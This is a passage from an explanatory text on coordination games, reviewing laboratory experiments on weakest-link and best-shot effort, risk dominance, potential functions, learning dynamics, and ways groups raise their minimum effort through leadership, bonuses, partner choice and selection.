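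Moving in turn removes much of the doubt about what others will do. Under the minimum rule, the first player can safely choose the best equilibrium level, because the second will match it. Under the maximum rule, the first player can do nothing and leave the second to choose between working and having no result. If neither player can see the other's choice before choosing, both may work or both may stay idle.

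*What Makes an Allocation Fair?* (Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, 2002) compared a sequential best-shot game with two games under the sum rule, one sequential and one simultaneous. In total, 126 students, 42 for each game, played 14 rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In each round, a player could buy up to 20 units at 10 cents each. One player in each pair, called Red, would have bought 9 units if acting alone, and the other, Blue, would have bought 8. Red moved first in both sequential games. The prediction for selfish players in both was that Red would buy nothing and earn $1.14, and Blue would buy 8 units and earn $0.35.

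In the last five rounds, 61 per cent of the pairs in the best-shot game reached exactly this outcome, compared with 17 per cent in the sequential game under the sum rule. In the simultaneous game, where the theory predicted that Red would buy 9 units and Blue none, the figure was 1 per cent.

The two sequential games differed mainly in how Blue responded to a Red player who bought nothing. Under the sum rule, Blue also bought nothing 31 per cent of the time, which left both with no earnings from the round. Under the maximum rule, Blue did so 11 per cent of the time. Andreoni and colleagues attribute the difference to the fairer options Red had passed up. Under the sum rule, each player could have bought 4 units and earned about 75 cents. Under the maximum rule, the players could reach the same result with equal earnings only if both bought 8 units, which would have cost Red 80 cents and gained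 Blue nothing.

In the sequential game under the sum rule, players rarely accepted the unequal outcome, even though the second player has more reason to work the less the first one does. This counts against an explanation that the economists Vesna Prasnikar and Alvin Roth gave in 1992, that best-shot players accept unequal outcomes because the second player has this incentive.

Some players missed the equilibrium or rejected it. Two Red players in the best-shot game wrongly concluded that moving first put them at a disadvantage, and kept buying 9 units for most of the experiment while their partners bought none. Another understood the game but alternated between 0 and 9 to share the burden. The 61 per cent figure also comes from players who moved in a fixed order. Competitors who choose at the same time cannot use such an order to work out who should make the effort, so Harrison and Hirshleifer's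 weaker sealed-bid results are probably the better guide for them.

### Speed and restraint

Three competitors can each move at any speed up to 10. Their restraint is how far they hold back below that top speed.

| Competitor | Speed | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 1 |

The fastest competitor is always the one with the least restraint, so

highest speed = 10 − lowest restraint.

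In this example, the highest speed is 9, which is 10 minus the lowest restraint, 1. If the highest speed decides the outcome, the race is best-shot in speed and weakest-link in restraint. If C slows from 9 to 8, the highest speed falls by one and the lowest restraint rises by one. If B slows from 5 to 4, neither changes. If C slows from 9 to 4, B becomes the fastest at 5, so C's final step from 5 to 4 has no effect.

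The convoy is the reverse case, because its slowest ship sets its pace. It is weakest-link if effort means speed, but best-shot if effort means restraint. Calling a race "weakest-link" is therefore ambiguous unless the effort is specified.

The relation also requires measuring every competitor's restraint from the same top speed. Suppose A can reach only 4, B 6 and C 10, and they are moving at 4, 5 and 8. Measured from their own limits, their restraints are 0, 1 and 2. The lowest is A's, although A is the slowest and is already moving at its limit. A rule that everyone must hold back by at least one unit would slow A and leave C's speed unchanged. Measured from 10 for all three, the restraints are 6, 5 and 2, and the lowest belongs to C, the fastest.

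### Who pays and who gains

The relation between speed and restraint is only arithmetic. It does not determine what a competitor loses by moving fast or by holding back, or who benefits from the outcome, so the equilibria of one game do not automatically apply to the other.

In the vaccine race with stakes of 2, 4 and 6, speeds of 0, 0 and 6 are an equilibrium, with corresponding restraints of 10, 10 and 4. Unequal efforts cannot be an equilibrium in a weakest-link game, but unequal restraints can be one here because the idle laboratories would save nothing by reducing their restraint. To reduce it, they would have to speed up, which costs money.

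Suppose the same three competitors are developing something dangerous, and a slower leader makes all of them safer. Each gains 2 for every unit of the lowest restraint among the three and loses 1 in lost sales for every unit of its own restraint. If all three choose a restraint of 5, each receives 5. If one cuts its restraint to 4 while the others stay at 5, it receives 4, so it has no reason to speed up. This race has weakest-link payoffs as well as the minimum rule, and any level of restraint shared by all three is an equilibrium.

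Suppose next that the sole leader also wins a prize worth 3. A competitor that cuts its restraint from 5 to 4 while the others stay at 5 now receives 7. Competitors have the same incentive to cut at every common restraint above zero, so the only common level that can last is zero, where each receives nothing. The lowest restraint still decides how safe everyone is, but, as in the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance would not be enough to sustain restraint. To make a restraint of 5 an equilibrium again, a planner would have to impose a penalty of more than 2 on anyone who fell below it.

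## Which effort level a group settles on

Equilibrium theory allows many possible outcomes for a weakest-link group, whether its members are dyke owners or cautious developers. Economists have run laboratory experiments to find out which one a group reaches.

### The 1990 experiment

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind with undergraduates at Texas A&M University. The students chose efforts from 1 to 7, and the table shows all the possible earnings in dollars for one round.

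| Own effort | Smallest effort in the group: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | | | | | | |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | | | | | |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | | | | |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | | | |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | | |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

The payoffs in the seven equilibria are on the diagonal and range from $0.70 to $1.30. An effort of 1 is the only choice with a certain payoff.

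Groups of 14 to 16 students played ten rounds without talking to one another. After each round, the experimenters usually announced only the smallest number chosen. Crawford notes that the results were much the same in the few groups that saw everybody's choices. A student could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session.

The students started with fairly high efforts. In the first round, 31 per cent chose 7 and only 2 per cent chose 1 (Crawford, *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, 1997). Efforts then fell quickly, and the minimum was 1 in all seven groups after the third round (Weber, *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*). Within ten rounds, 72 per cent of the students were choosing 1, and nobody could earn more than $0.70 a round.

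Some of the groups then played five rounds in which effort was free. A student could no longer lose anything by choosing 7, and 84 per cent did so at once, rising to 96 per cent by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the original payoffs, efforts fell again, and 84 per cent of the students were choosing 1 within five rounds. Confusion about the rules is therefore unlikely to explain the low efforts. The students also knew how good the high result was, since they had just been earning it.

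### Pairs and larger groups

Van Huyck and colleagues also had students play in pairs, with the same payoff table. When partners stayed together, 90 per cent of the students reached 7 within seven rounds. When students changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend.

Crawford's explanation is that only students with a fixed partner seemed to choose numbers to influence later rounds. A student who stays at 7 while a fixed partner is at 3 loses money now, but may get it back. If the partner tries a 5, the pair's minimum immediately rises to 5, and the partner has a reason to go further. When partners change, the benefit of such patience goes mostly to strangers. In a group of 15, a student who tries a higher number will usually see no change in the minimum, because somebody else is still choosing the lowest number.

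Weber pooled the results of several experiments with seven effort levels. The table shows the smallest effort in each group in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 | Minimum of 2 to 6 | Minimum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

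The lower rows contain few groups, but the results within each row hardly vary. The largest change is between groups of two and groups of three. Marc Knez and Colin Camerer, who ran many of the three-person groups, suggested that a third member makes beliefs harder to work out, because each player then has to consider what the other two expect of each other as well as what they expect of him.

Weber adds that groups which had fallen to the lowest level were unable to raise their minimum afterwards.

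### How sure a player has to be

A player can think well of every other member and still be right to avoid 7. Suppose a student is deciding between 7 and 1, and expects everyone else to choose one of those two numbers. If all the others choose 7, he earns $1.30 by joining them. If even one of them chooses 1, he earns $0.10. An effort of 1 gives him $0.70 in either case. If p is the probability that all the others choose 7, he does at least as well with 7 when

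1.30 × p + 0.10 × (1 − p) ≥ 0.70,

so p has to be at least one half.

In a pair, p is the chance that one other person chooses 7, but in a group of 15, fourteen others have to choose it. If each does so independently with probability q, the chance that they all do is q¹⁴. For that chance to reach one half, q must be about 0.95, compared with 0.71 in a group of three and 0.87 in a group of six. A student who was 90 per cent sure that each of the fourteen others would choose 7 would put the chance that they all did at 23 per cent. He could expect to earn about $0.37 by choosing 7, roughly half of what he would get for certain by choosing 1.

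All the members know that 7 by everyone is best for everyone, whatever the group's size. But Crawford points out that a player also needs to think it likely that the others all find 7 the obvious choice and expect everybody else to do the same. Most people seem to regard 7 as a good bet in a small group and a bad one in a large group, and they make this view correct by acting on it.

The figure of 0.95 depends on the players choosing independently. If something makes their choices correlated, such as a custom they all know, the chance that all fourteen choose 7 can be much higher than q¹⁴.

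Two thirds of the students first chose a level from 2 to 6, so comparing only 1 and 7 leaves out most of their choices. Each step up costs $0.10 and earns $0.20 if everyone else chooses the higher level or above, so it is worth taking if the probability of that is at least one half. Judged by the actual first-round choices, the step from 6 to 7 was almost certain to lose money in a group of 15. If each of the other fourteen chooses 7 with probability 0.31, the chance that they all do is less than one in ten million. The step from 1 to 2 was a good bet, because only 2 per cent of students chose 1 and the chance that none of the other fourteen did was about 75 per cent.

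Doubt about the other players explains why a sensible player would start well below 7, but not why every group fell to 1.

### Risk dominance and the potential

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance, a test for choosing between two equilibria that compares the losses from guessing wrong about the other player. *An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) applies it to two players who can each choose an effort of 1 or 2. Each unit of the joint result is worth 1 to each player, and each unit of effort costs c. In the 1990 experiment, c was one half, because a unit of effort cost $0.10 and a unit of the result was worth $0.20.

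A player who chooses 2 when the other chooses 1 loses c, and a player who chooses 1 when the other chooses 2 loses 1 − c. If c is below one half, the first loss is smaller and high effort is risk-dominant, while low effort is risk-dominant if c is above one half. The risk-dominant effort is also the best choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose 1 or 2. When c is exactly one half, as it was for the Texas pairs, neither effort level is risk-dominant.

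Theorists have not agreed on how to extend risk dominance to larger groups. Goeree and Holt use a related idea, the potential, which combines the incentives of all the players in a single function. For a weakest-link game it is

V = smallest effort − c × (sum of all efforts).

When one player changes his effort, V changes by the same amount as his payoff. Suppose three players all choose effort 5 and c is one half. Each receives 2.5, and V is 5 − 7.5 = −2.5. If one of them drops to 4, the smallest effort falls by 1 and his cost falls by 0.5, so his payoff falls by 0.5. V also falls by 0.5, to 4 − 7 = −3. The two changes are equal because the other players' costs, which are also part of V, stay the same when only he moves.

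If n players all choose the same effort e, the potential simplifies to

V = e × (1 − n × c).

The potential is greatest at the highest effort if n × c is below 1, and at the lowest effort if n × c is above 1. For a group of two, this is the same as the risk-dominance test. If c is one half, the potential is the same at every shared effort level in a group of two, and greatest at the lowest effort in any larger group. If c is 0.1, it is greatest at the highest effort in groups of up to nine.

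The potential differs from the group's total payoff, which at a common effort e is n × e × (1 − c). The total counts the benefit of the joint result once for every member, so it rises with effort whenever c is below 1. The potential counts the benefit only once but includes everyone's costs. When c is between 1/n and 1, all the players would be better off at the highest effort, but the potential is greatest at the lowest. That range widens as the group grows.

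### Players who make errors

Taken literally, the potential predicts that players will all choose the lowest effort or all choose the highest, but real players' choices vary. Goeree and Holt therefore use a noisy version, in which players are more likely to choose efforts with higher expected payoffs but don't always choose the best one.

A member of a pair who raises his effort slightly above e raises the joint result only if the other player's effort is higher than e. The expected gain per unit of extra effort is therefore the probability that the other is above e, minus c. In a group of three, both of the others must be above e, so the probability is squared if they choose independently. If 60 per cent of players are above e, a small increase raises the joint result 60 per cent of the time in a pair, 36 per cent in a group of three and less than 0.1 per cent in a group of 15.

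In the model, the frequency of each effort then satisfies

μ × f′(e) = f(e) × (P(e) − c),

where f(e) is how common an effort of e is, f′(e) is how quickly that frequency changes as effort rises, P(e) is the probability that all the others are above e, and μ measures how error-prone the players are. Higher efforts become more common as long as P(e) exceeds c, and less common after that. If μ is very large, the players choose almost at random. As μ approaches zero, their choices approach the effort that maximises the potential.

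This noisy game has only one equilibrium for a given μ, and a higher cost of effort always shifts it towards lower effort. Players can reach it without knowing anything about a potential function. Goeree and Holt, in earlier work with Simon Anderson, showed that it is enough for each player to keep adjusting his effort, with some random error, in whichever direction would raise his own expected payoff.

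### Changing only the cost of effort

Goeree and Holt tested the theory by changing only the cost of effort, c. They recruited 60 students at the University of Virginia for six sessions of ten. The students played ten rounds in pairs, with partners drawn at random each round. Each student chose any effort between 110 and 170, fractions included, and earned the smaller of the two efforts in cents, minus c times their own effort. Goeree and Holt set c at 0.25 in three sessions and 0.75 in the other three.

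At both costs, any effort level that both players choose is an equilibrium, and both earn the most when they choose 170. When the effort cost c is 0.75, they earn 42.5 cents each if both choose 170 and 27.5 cents each if both choose 110. But a player who chooses 170 loses 17.5 cents if the other chooses 110. When c is 0.25, the same player still earns 67.5 cents, compared with 82.5 cents for choosing 110 as well.

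Average effort started around 140, near the middle of the range, in both the low-cost and high-cost sessions. By the fifth round the two averages had clearly separated. In the last three rounds the average was 159 in the low-cost sessions and 126 in the high-cost sessions. All the low-cost choices in those rounds were above 140, and almost all the high-cost choices were below it. The noisy model, with μ fitted to the same data, gave averages of 154 and 126.

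The researchers then used that value of μ to predict effort in new sessions with groups of three. With a cost of 0.5, efforts fell and ended close to the predicted average of 129. With a cost of 0.1, efforts rose as predicted, but they passed the predicted average of 154 and stayed at the maximum after the seventh round.

The table compares the potential with the results of both sets of experiments.

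| Experiment | n × c | The potential favours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Huyck and colleagues, groups of 14–16, free effort | 0 | Highest effort | 96% at the top by round 5 |
| Goeree and Holt, groups of three, cost 0.1 | 0.3 | Highest effort | Rose to the top |
| Goeree and Holt, changing pairs, cost 0.25 | 0.5 | Highest effort | Rose to 159 out of 170 |
| Van Huyck and colleagues, changing pairs | 1 | Neither | No clear trend |
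| Van Huyck and colleagues, fixed pairs | 1 | Neither | 90% at the top by round 7 |
| Goeree and Holt, changing pairs, cost 0.75 | 1.5 | Lowest effort | Fell to 126, where 110 is the lowest |
| Goeree and Holt, groups of three, cost 0.5 | 1.5 | Lowest effort | Fell to about 129 |
| Van Huyck and colleagues, groups of 14–16 | 7 to 8 | Lowest effort | 72% at the bottom within 10 rounds |

Whenever the potential makes a prediction, it gets the direction right. But it describes a single round, so it leaves out what players in fixed pairs may gain by setting an example for later rounds. Goeree and Holt also remark that the large Texas groups were an extreme case. In those groups n × c was seven or more, far above the critical value of 1, so a complete collapse is less surprising than it first seems.

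### How the minimum falls

Risk dominance predicts first choices much less well. It implies that the students in the large Texas groups should have chosen 1 from the start, but only 2 per cent did. The rule that players pick the equilibrium with the highest payoff was right for 31 per cent. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2009), in *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, likewise found that, among models in which players choose an equilibrium with some error, the highest-payoff equilibrium fits first choices better than the risk-dominant one. A theory must therefore also explain how groups move from high first choices to low final ones.

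Crawford (1995), in *Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games*, proposed a model of how players learn from one round to the next. In the simplified version in his 1997 paper, a player's new effort is

(1 − β) × own last effort + β × last minimum + a random shock.

β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the player responds to the last result. The shock represents strategic uncertainty, which arises because players who have seen the same minimum may still draw different conclusions from it. The shocks shrink as players learn to predict one another.

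Without the shocks, the minimum would never fall. If the last minimum was 4 and β is 0.25, a player who chose 6 moves to 5.5 and a player who chose 4 stays at 4. The higher efforts would gradually fall towards the lowest, and the group would settle at its first-round minimum. In the real groups, however, the minimum fell on nine of the thirteen occasions when it was not already at 1.

Shocks push the minimum down because upward and downward shocks don't cancel out. If one player at the bottom goes down by one while another goes up by one, the minimum still falls by one. In the next round, everybody else moves part of the way towards the new minimum, and there is another set of shocks. The downward pull is stronger in a larger group. If shocks are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the lowest of 15 is on average 1.74 standard deviations below the mean, compared with about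 0.85 for the lowest of three.

Crawford estimated the numbers for the large Texas groups. The starting average was 5.45 and β was 0.25. The spread of the players' beliefs, added up over all the rounds, was very unlikely to be less than 10. The predicted final effort is then at most

5.45 − 1.74 × 0.25 × 10 = 1.10,

which is almost exactly where the groups ended.

He compares the process to a faculty meeting that cannot start until everyone has arrived. All the members want it to begin on time, but nobody wants to wait, so each tries to arrive at the same time as the last of the others. They might as well all be punctual if they could predict one another perfectly, but they cannot, so somebody is always a little late, and those who waited come later next time. By the time they can predict one another's arrival, the meeting starts later than any of them wanted.

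The model also explains why the Texas students who changed partners every round showed no trend. At a cost of one half, a player with a random partner should raise his effort to the population median, where only half of the others are above him. A few low choices barely affect the median, and shocks are as likely to move it up as down. By the same reasoning, a player in Goeree and Holt's experiment should choose a level that only a quarter of the others exceed when the cost is 0.25, and one that three quarters exceed when it is 0.75. Crawford's approach therefore also predicts that effort will rise at the lower cost and fall at the higher one, so the experiment does not decide between the two theories.

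A second experiment by the Texas researchers, published in 1991, gives some support to the idea that the minimum rule pulls effort down. They made payoffs depend on the median effort in groups of nine, and in all twelve trials the median stayed where it had been in the first round. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, warn against reading too much into the comparison, because the median game also had much heavier penalties for being far from the group, which gave players more reason to stay close together whatever the rule.

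The two theories differ on whether a group's history matters. The noisy equilibrium is the same wherever a group starts, and its players never stop making errors. In Crawford's model the errors die out, and a group settles at a level that depends partly on accidents in the early rounds. Goeree and Holt's own data include examples of this. One of their three high-cost sessions had unusually low efforts in the first three rounds and finished at an average of 112, compared with 131 and 135 in the other two. In the single three-person session with a cost of 0.1, efforts stopped varying once they reached the maximum. The potential is probably a good guide to the direction in which a group will drift, but a poor guide to the level at which a particular group will stop.

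### Exceptions to the rule

Even the direction is less certain when n × c is not far from 1. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, collected data from eight earlier stag-hunt experiments, with 970 participants, and ran a new one. For each game, they calculated the highest probability that the other player hunts hare at which hunting stag is still worthwhile. They call this probability the size of stag's basin of attraction, and stag is risk-dominant if it is above one half.

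In one stag hunt game, two players who both hunted stag got 90 each, and two who both hunted hare got 60 each. If they chose differently, the hare hunter got 85 and the stag hunter got 40. Hunting stag was worthwhile only if the chance that the other player hunted hare was at most 20 per cent, so hare was clearly risk-dominant. Yet half of the players chose stag in the last of 15 rounds. In another game, the hare hunter got 45 and the stag hunter got 20 if they chose differently. Stag was then worthwhile as long as the chance that the other player hunted hare was at most 53 per cent, which made stag risk-dominant, but only 40 per cent of players chose it.

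Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most players to choose the better equilibrium. In a third game, where stag was narrowly risk-dominant, more than 90 per cent of players in one session ended up choosing it, but fewer than 20 per cent did in another. The size of the basin still helps predict how many players choose stag. In the new experiment, the share choosing it in the last round was 9 per cent with the smallest basin (0.09) and 97 per cent with the largest (0.77). Players' attitudes to risk made no difference to the results.

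Players who saw sixteen of these games on the screen at once chose stag less often than players who saw only one. In one game, stag became common over the rounds when it was the only game on the screen, although it was not risk-dominant. These stag hunts are not all weakest-link games, since a hare hunter's payoff here depends on what the other player does. But if people's choices in a two-player, two-choice game depend on what else is on the screen, people are unlikely to follow a formula exactly in a larger game.

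After reviewing the experiments up to 2006, Devetag and Ortmann concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They accept that the 1990 result is easy to reproduce, and list several teams that found the same collapse in groups of 6 to 14. But they argue that small changes to the design often lead to higher efforts. In one experiment, players had 101 levels to choose from instead of seven and twice as many rounds, and they tended to try higher levels. With smaller steps, a player risks very little by testing a higher level. Another experiment had more rounds with smaller payments in each, which also reduced how much players could lose by exploring. The groups did better, though not all of them reached the highest level.

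Devetag and Ortmann also admit that few of these studies changed only one thing at a time, which makes it hard to tell how much each feature contributed. Their conclusion about behaviour outside the laboratory depends on how many real projects have the features that help. A company whose teams meet every week is better placed to coordinate than 15 students who cannot talk to one another. The 1990 design may be the better model for competitors who rarely see one another's efforts and cannot risk many failed attempts.

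### When nobody knows how much is enough

In all of these experiments, the players knew exactly what each level of effort would achieve. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) studied groups that have to reach a threshold to avoid a loss and may not know where it is. They give vaccination as an example, since nobody knows in advance what vaccination rate will stop a new variant.

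The 580 participants were students in Vienna, who played in groups of ten. Each had 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them. The first ten tokens cost €0.10 each and the rest €0.50 each, and every token contributed returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group missed the threshold, every member lost €15. In the weakest-link version, the smallest contribution had to reach the threshold, which was either 15 tokens or a random number from 10 to 20. In the sum version, the group's total had to reach ten times that number.

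Each group member made one decision without communicating. The researchers then reshuffled the groups, and members made non-binding pledges about how much they would contribute before deciding again. The table shows the average chance of reaching the threshold.

| Threshold | Weakest link, no pledges | Weakest link, pledges | Sum, no pledges | Sum, pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 30% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
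| Anywhere from 10 to 20 per member | 2% | 15% | 37% | 50% |

Uncertainty made little difference under the sum rule but sharply reduced groups' chance of success under the minimum rule. With pledges, even a narrow range of 14 to 16 tokens cut that chance to 46 per cent.

The potential also fails to predict the 90 per cent figure. Contributing 15 tokens costs a member €2.75, net of his own return on them. Ten members together pay €27.50, which is more than the €15 that the potential counts as the benefit, so the potential predicts that they will contribute nothing. The groups succeeded anyway, probably because a known threshold of 15 gave all the members the same number to pledge and they could see one another pledge it.

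A member also needs less confidence in the others when the threshold is known. He should contribute 15 tokens if the chance that all nine others will do the same is at least 2.75/15, or 18 per cent, which requires him to be about 83 per cent sure of each. If the threshold could be anywhere from 10 to 20, each token above the tenth costs him €0.45 and removes only one eleventh of the risk of losing €15, so he has to be about 88 per cent sure that each of the others will contribute at least as much.

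Uncertainty hardly changed the average contribution. With a known threshold and pledges, 99 per cent of the weakest-link players gave at least 15 tokens, and the lowest contribution was 10. With the wide range of possible thresholds, 83 per cent still gave at least 15, but 5 per cent gave nothing. At that rate, about 40 per cent of randomly formed groups of ten would contain at least one person who gave nothing. In the experiment, 40 per cent of the groups had a member who gave fewer than 10 tokens, and those groups were certain to fail however much the others gave.

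## How the minimum can be raised

A group stuck at a low minimum can escape if its members come to expect more of one another, the rewards for high effort increase, the least willing members leave, or everyone makes a binding promise. Higher expectations alone can raise the minimum only to the slowest member's ideal level. To go beyond that, somebody has to pay or help the slowest member, a problem that is common between states.

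### Growing a group from two members

Small groups coordinate much better than large ones, and most large organisations were once small. Weber therefore tested whether a pair that had reached the highest effort could sustain it as the group grew. Players chose an effort from 1 to 7, and Weber set every payment $0.40 lower than in the 1990 experiment, so a player who chose 7 could lose $0.30 in a round.

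Twelve sessions began with two students playing several rounds as a pair. Others joined, nearly always one at a time, until the group had 12 members. Everyone knew the schedule in advance. In nine sessions, the waiting students sat in the room and saw the minimum after each round. In the other three, they waited elsewhere and learned nothing about earlier results. Five more groups had 12 members from the start.

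| Type of group | Number of groups | Result with 12 members |
|---|---|---|
| 12 members from the start | 5 | Minimum fell to 1 in all five |
| Grown, newcomers knew past results | 9 | First minimum with 12 members: 7, 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 |
| Grown, newcomers did not know | 3 | First minimum with 12 members: 1, 1, 1 |

Even in the three informed groups that ended at 1, the minimum stayed above 1 until the group had at least nine members. In the uninformed groups, the minimum fell below 7 by the time they had four members and reached 1 by the time they had eight.

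A newcomer who has watched the others keep the minimum at 7 for many rounds has little reason to doubt them, and they have only one new person to worry about. A newcomer who hasn't seen those rounds is like a player in a first round, and the others know it. In Weber's model, this makes everyone's choices more erratic, even those of the experienced members.

A growing group can also come to expect the minimum to fall. In one session, members came to expect a drop of one whenever somebody joined, and several lowered their efforts in advance. In a later experiment by Weber, four students acting as managers decided when to add members. All four added them too quickly at first, and the minimum dropped. Two started again more slowly and finished with 12-member groups at minimums of 6 and 7.

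Nine informed groups are too few to show how often this method would work. Weber acknowledges that it also does not help a group that is already large and stuck.

### Messages and leaders

Communication can also raise the minimum. *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure* (Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, 2015) reviews earlier experiments in which a message from one player helped pairs to coordinate in a stag hunt, and messages from both helped more. Messages from every member also raised efficiency in larger weakest-link groups, and advice from earlier players helped to some extent. A single speech is less reliable. In an experiment that Cartwright and colleagues describe, one player read out a statement urging the others to coordinate, which worked in groups of two but not ten.

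A leader can also set an example. Cartwright and colleagues had one member of a four-person group choose first, in view of the others. The minimum was 1 at some point in 37 of the groups with leaders. In twelve of these, it later rose to 5 or more, each time after a leader had chosen 6 or 7. No group without a leader recovered to that level. Followers chose 5.5 on average after a leader chose 7, compared with 3.0 in four-person groups without leaders. Volunteers did no better as leaders than people picked at random. Cartwright and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to leaders who did not choose high numbers.

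Dong and colleagues used harsher payoffs. Four players chose efforts from 0 to 40 in steps of ten, and each received

200 + 6 × (smallest effort) − 5 × (own effort).

If all four players move from 0 to 40, each gains 40 points, but a player who moves alone loses 200. Moving is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a five-sixths chance that the other three will all move too. If they choose independently, the player has to be about 94 per cent sure of each.

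In each of 27 groups whose minimum effort had fallen to 0 after ten rounds, one member became the leader. Some leaders suggested an effort level, and others chose their own effort before the rest of the group. Average effort rose at once, but after another ten rounds the minimum was 0 again in all 27 groups. Leaders present from the beginning did better, although only 30 to 40 per cent of their groups avoided the lowest level.

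The experimenters asked followers how they would respond to every possible suggestion or choice by the leader. A sizeable minority would have chosen 0 whatever the leader did, and a single such follower makes high effort a loss for everyone else. Leadership probably worked better in Cartwright and colleagues' experiment because a unit of effort there cost half of what it could earn, compared with five sixths here.

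### A temporary bonus

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested whether a larger bonus could increase effort in a group that had already failed to coordinate. Players were grouped into imaginary firms of four employees, and each employee's bonus depended on the lowest effort in the firm. The bonus began low, and most firms fell to the lowest effort. The experimenters then raised the bonus.

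The bonus is the 6 in the payoff formula above, which comes from this line of experiments. If it rises to 8, each employee gains 120 points instead of 40 from a joint move from 0 to 40. The required chance that the other three will also choose 40 falls from five sixths to five eighths.

Raising the bonus improved coordination, but a large increase worked no better than a small one. Incentives within a single round can't easily explain this. With these payoffs, the potential favours the highest effort only if the bonus is above 20, more than three times the starting rate. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the bonus worked mainly as a signal. The employees had probably long understood that they would all be better off if everyone made a high effort, but none of them knew when the others would raise theirs. Almost all of them raised their effort when the bonus went up, and many who hesitated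 followed once they saw the others' choices. Restarting the game without a higher bonus did not have this effect. A longer history of failure weakened the effect of the bonus but did not remove it.

Effort fell little when the experimenters later reduced the bonus. But in the large Texas groups, effort collapsed again once it stopped being free, although 96 per cent of the students had been choosing 7. Group size may explain the difference. If 4 per cent of players choose less than 7, about 15 per cent of randomly formed groups of four will contain at least one of them, compared with 46 per cent of groups of 15. Brandts and Cooper's employees could also see everyone's effort, so they knew whether the whole group had raised it.

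Continental Airlines used a similar bonus in the mid-1990s, when it began rewarding staff for punctual arrivals. A late departure ties up gates and crews that other flights need, so one team gains little by hurrying if the others are slow. According to a study by Marc Knez and Duncan Simester that Brandts and Cooper cite, covering the whole company was important because employees could then expect colleagues in other units to work harder too.

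### Choosing partners

In most of these experiments, a player had to accept whoever was in the group. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, let players choose their partners. Each member of a group of eight picked an effort from 1 to 7 and named the people he wanted to work with. Two players worked together only if each had named the other. The smallest effort among a player and his partners set his result, and his earnings were proportional to his number of partners.

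Suppose seven of eight players choose 7 and the eighth chooses 5. A player at 7 earns 90 points if he works with everybody. If he drops the one at 5, he earns six sevenths of 130, or 111. But if three of his seven possible partners choose 5, dropping them leaves him with four sevenths of 130, or 74, which is less than the 90 he would earn in that round by keeping them.

| Groups of eight | Number of groups | Average effort in round 1 | Average minimum over 30 rounds |
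|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partners | 8 | 5.66 | 2.93 |
| Chosen partners | 10 | 5.99 | 6.27 |

Groups that could choose their partners started at about the same level as groups that could not. Nine of the ten groups with a choice reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds. Groups of 24 also reached the highest effort, but only when they could choose their partners.

Players rarely dropped a partner who had contributed at least as much as they had. They dropped a partner who had contributed less than they had, and the least among their partners, 38.5 per cent of the time. About three quarters of the low contributors who were dropped chose a higher effort in the next round, and most still wanted to work with the person who had dropped them. In about half of all cases, dropping a partner reduced the player's own earnings in that round. These losses did not last, because once almost everyone had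 moved to an effort of 7, there was hardly anyone left to drop.

Excluding a member works only if the others can carry on safely without them. A network administrator can refuse connections from a badly protected computer, and two authors can finish an article without a slow colleague. On Hirshleifer's island, excluding a neighbour is useless, because the sea still comes in over his dyke.

### Selecting who takes part

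An organiser with more applicants than places can choose among them by the effort they offer. In 2012 the Russian government awarded four national mobile-phone licences to applicants who had to commit to future investment. Sherstyuk, Karmanskaya and Teslia studied this kind of contest experimentally in *Bidding with money or action plans?* (2016). Eight players competed for four places in a weakest-link game, and those without a place earned nothing.

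| How players got a place | Average minimum, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| No selection, fixed groups of four | 2.79 |
| Lottery | 3.11 |
| Auction | 4.28 |
| Highest proposed efforts, which players could revise | 5.33 |
| Highest proposed efforts, binding | 6.97 |

Binding proposals leave only one equilibrium, in which everyone proposes 7. If all eight players propose 5, each has an even chance of a place worth 110 points, so he can expect 55. If he proposes 6 instead, he is sure of a place and earns 100. The same reasoning applies whenever all eight propose the same number below 7. At 7 nobody can go higher, and a player who goes lower loses his chance of a place.

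When players could revise their proposals, all of them proposed 7 in every round, since doing so cost them nothing. The proposals therefore gave no information about who would work hard. In two of the five sessions the winners kept to 7, but in the other three their efforts were lower and more erratic.

An auction might select confident players, because a place is worth more than 110 points only if the minimum is 6 or 7. The winners paid an average of 112 points for a place but then earned only 91 from it. The higher minimum may therefore have come partly from overconfidence, which players might lose after enough bad rounds.

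Groups that switched from one selection rule to another did no better overall than groups without that experience. Unlike Brandts and Cooper's bonus, binding proposals seem to raise effort only while they remain in force.

### Promises to match the others

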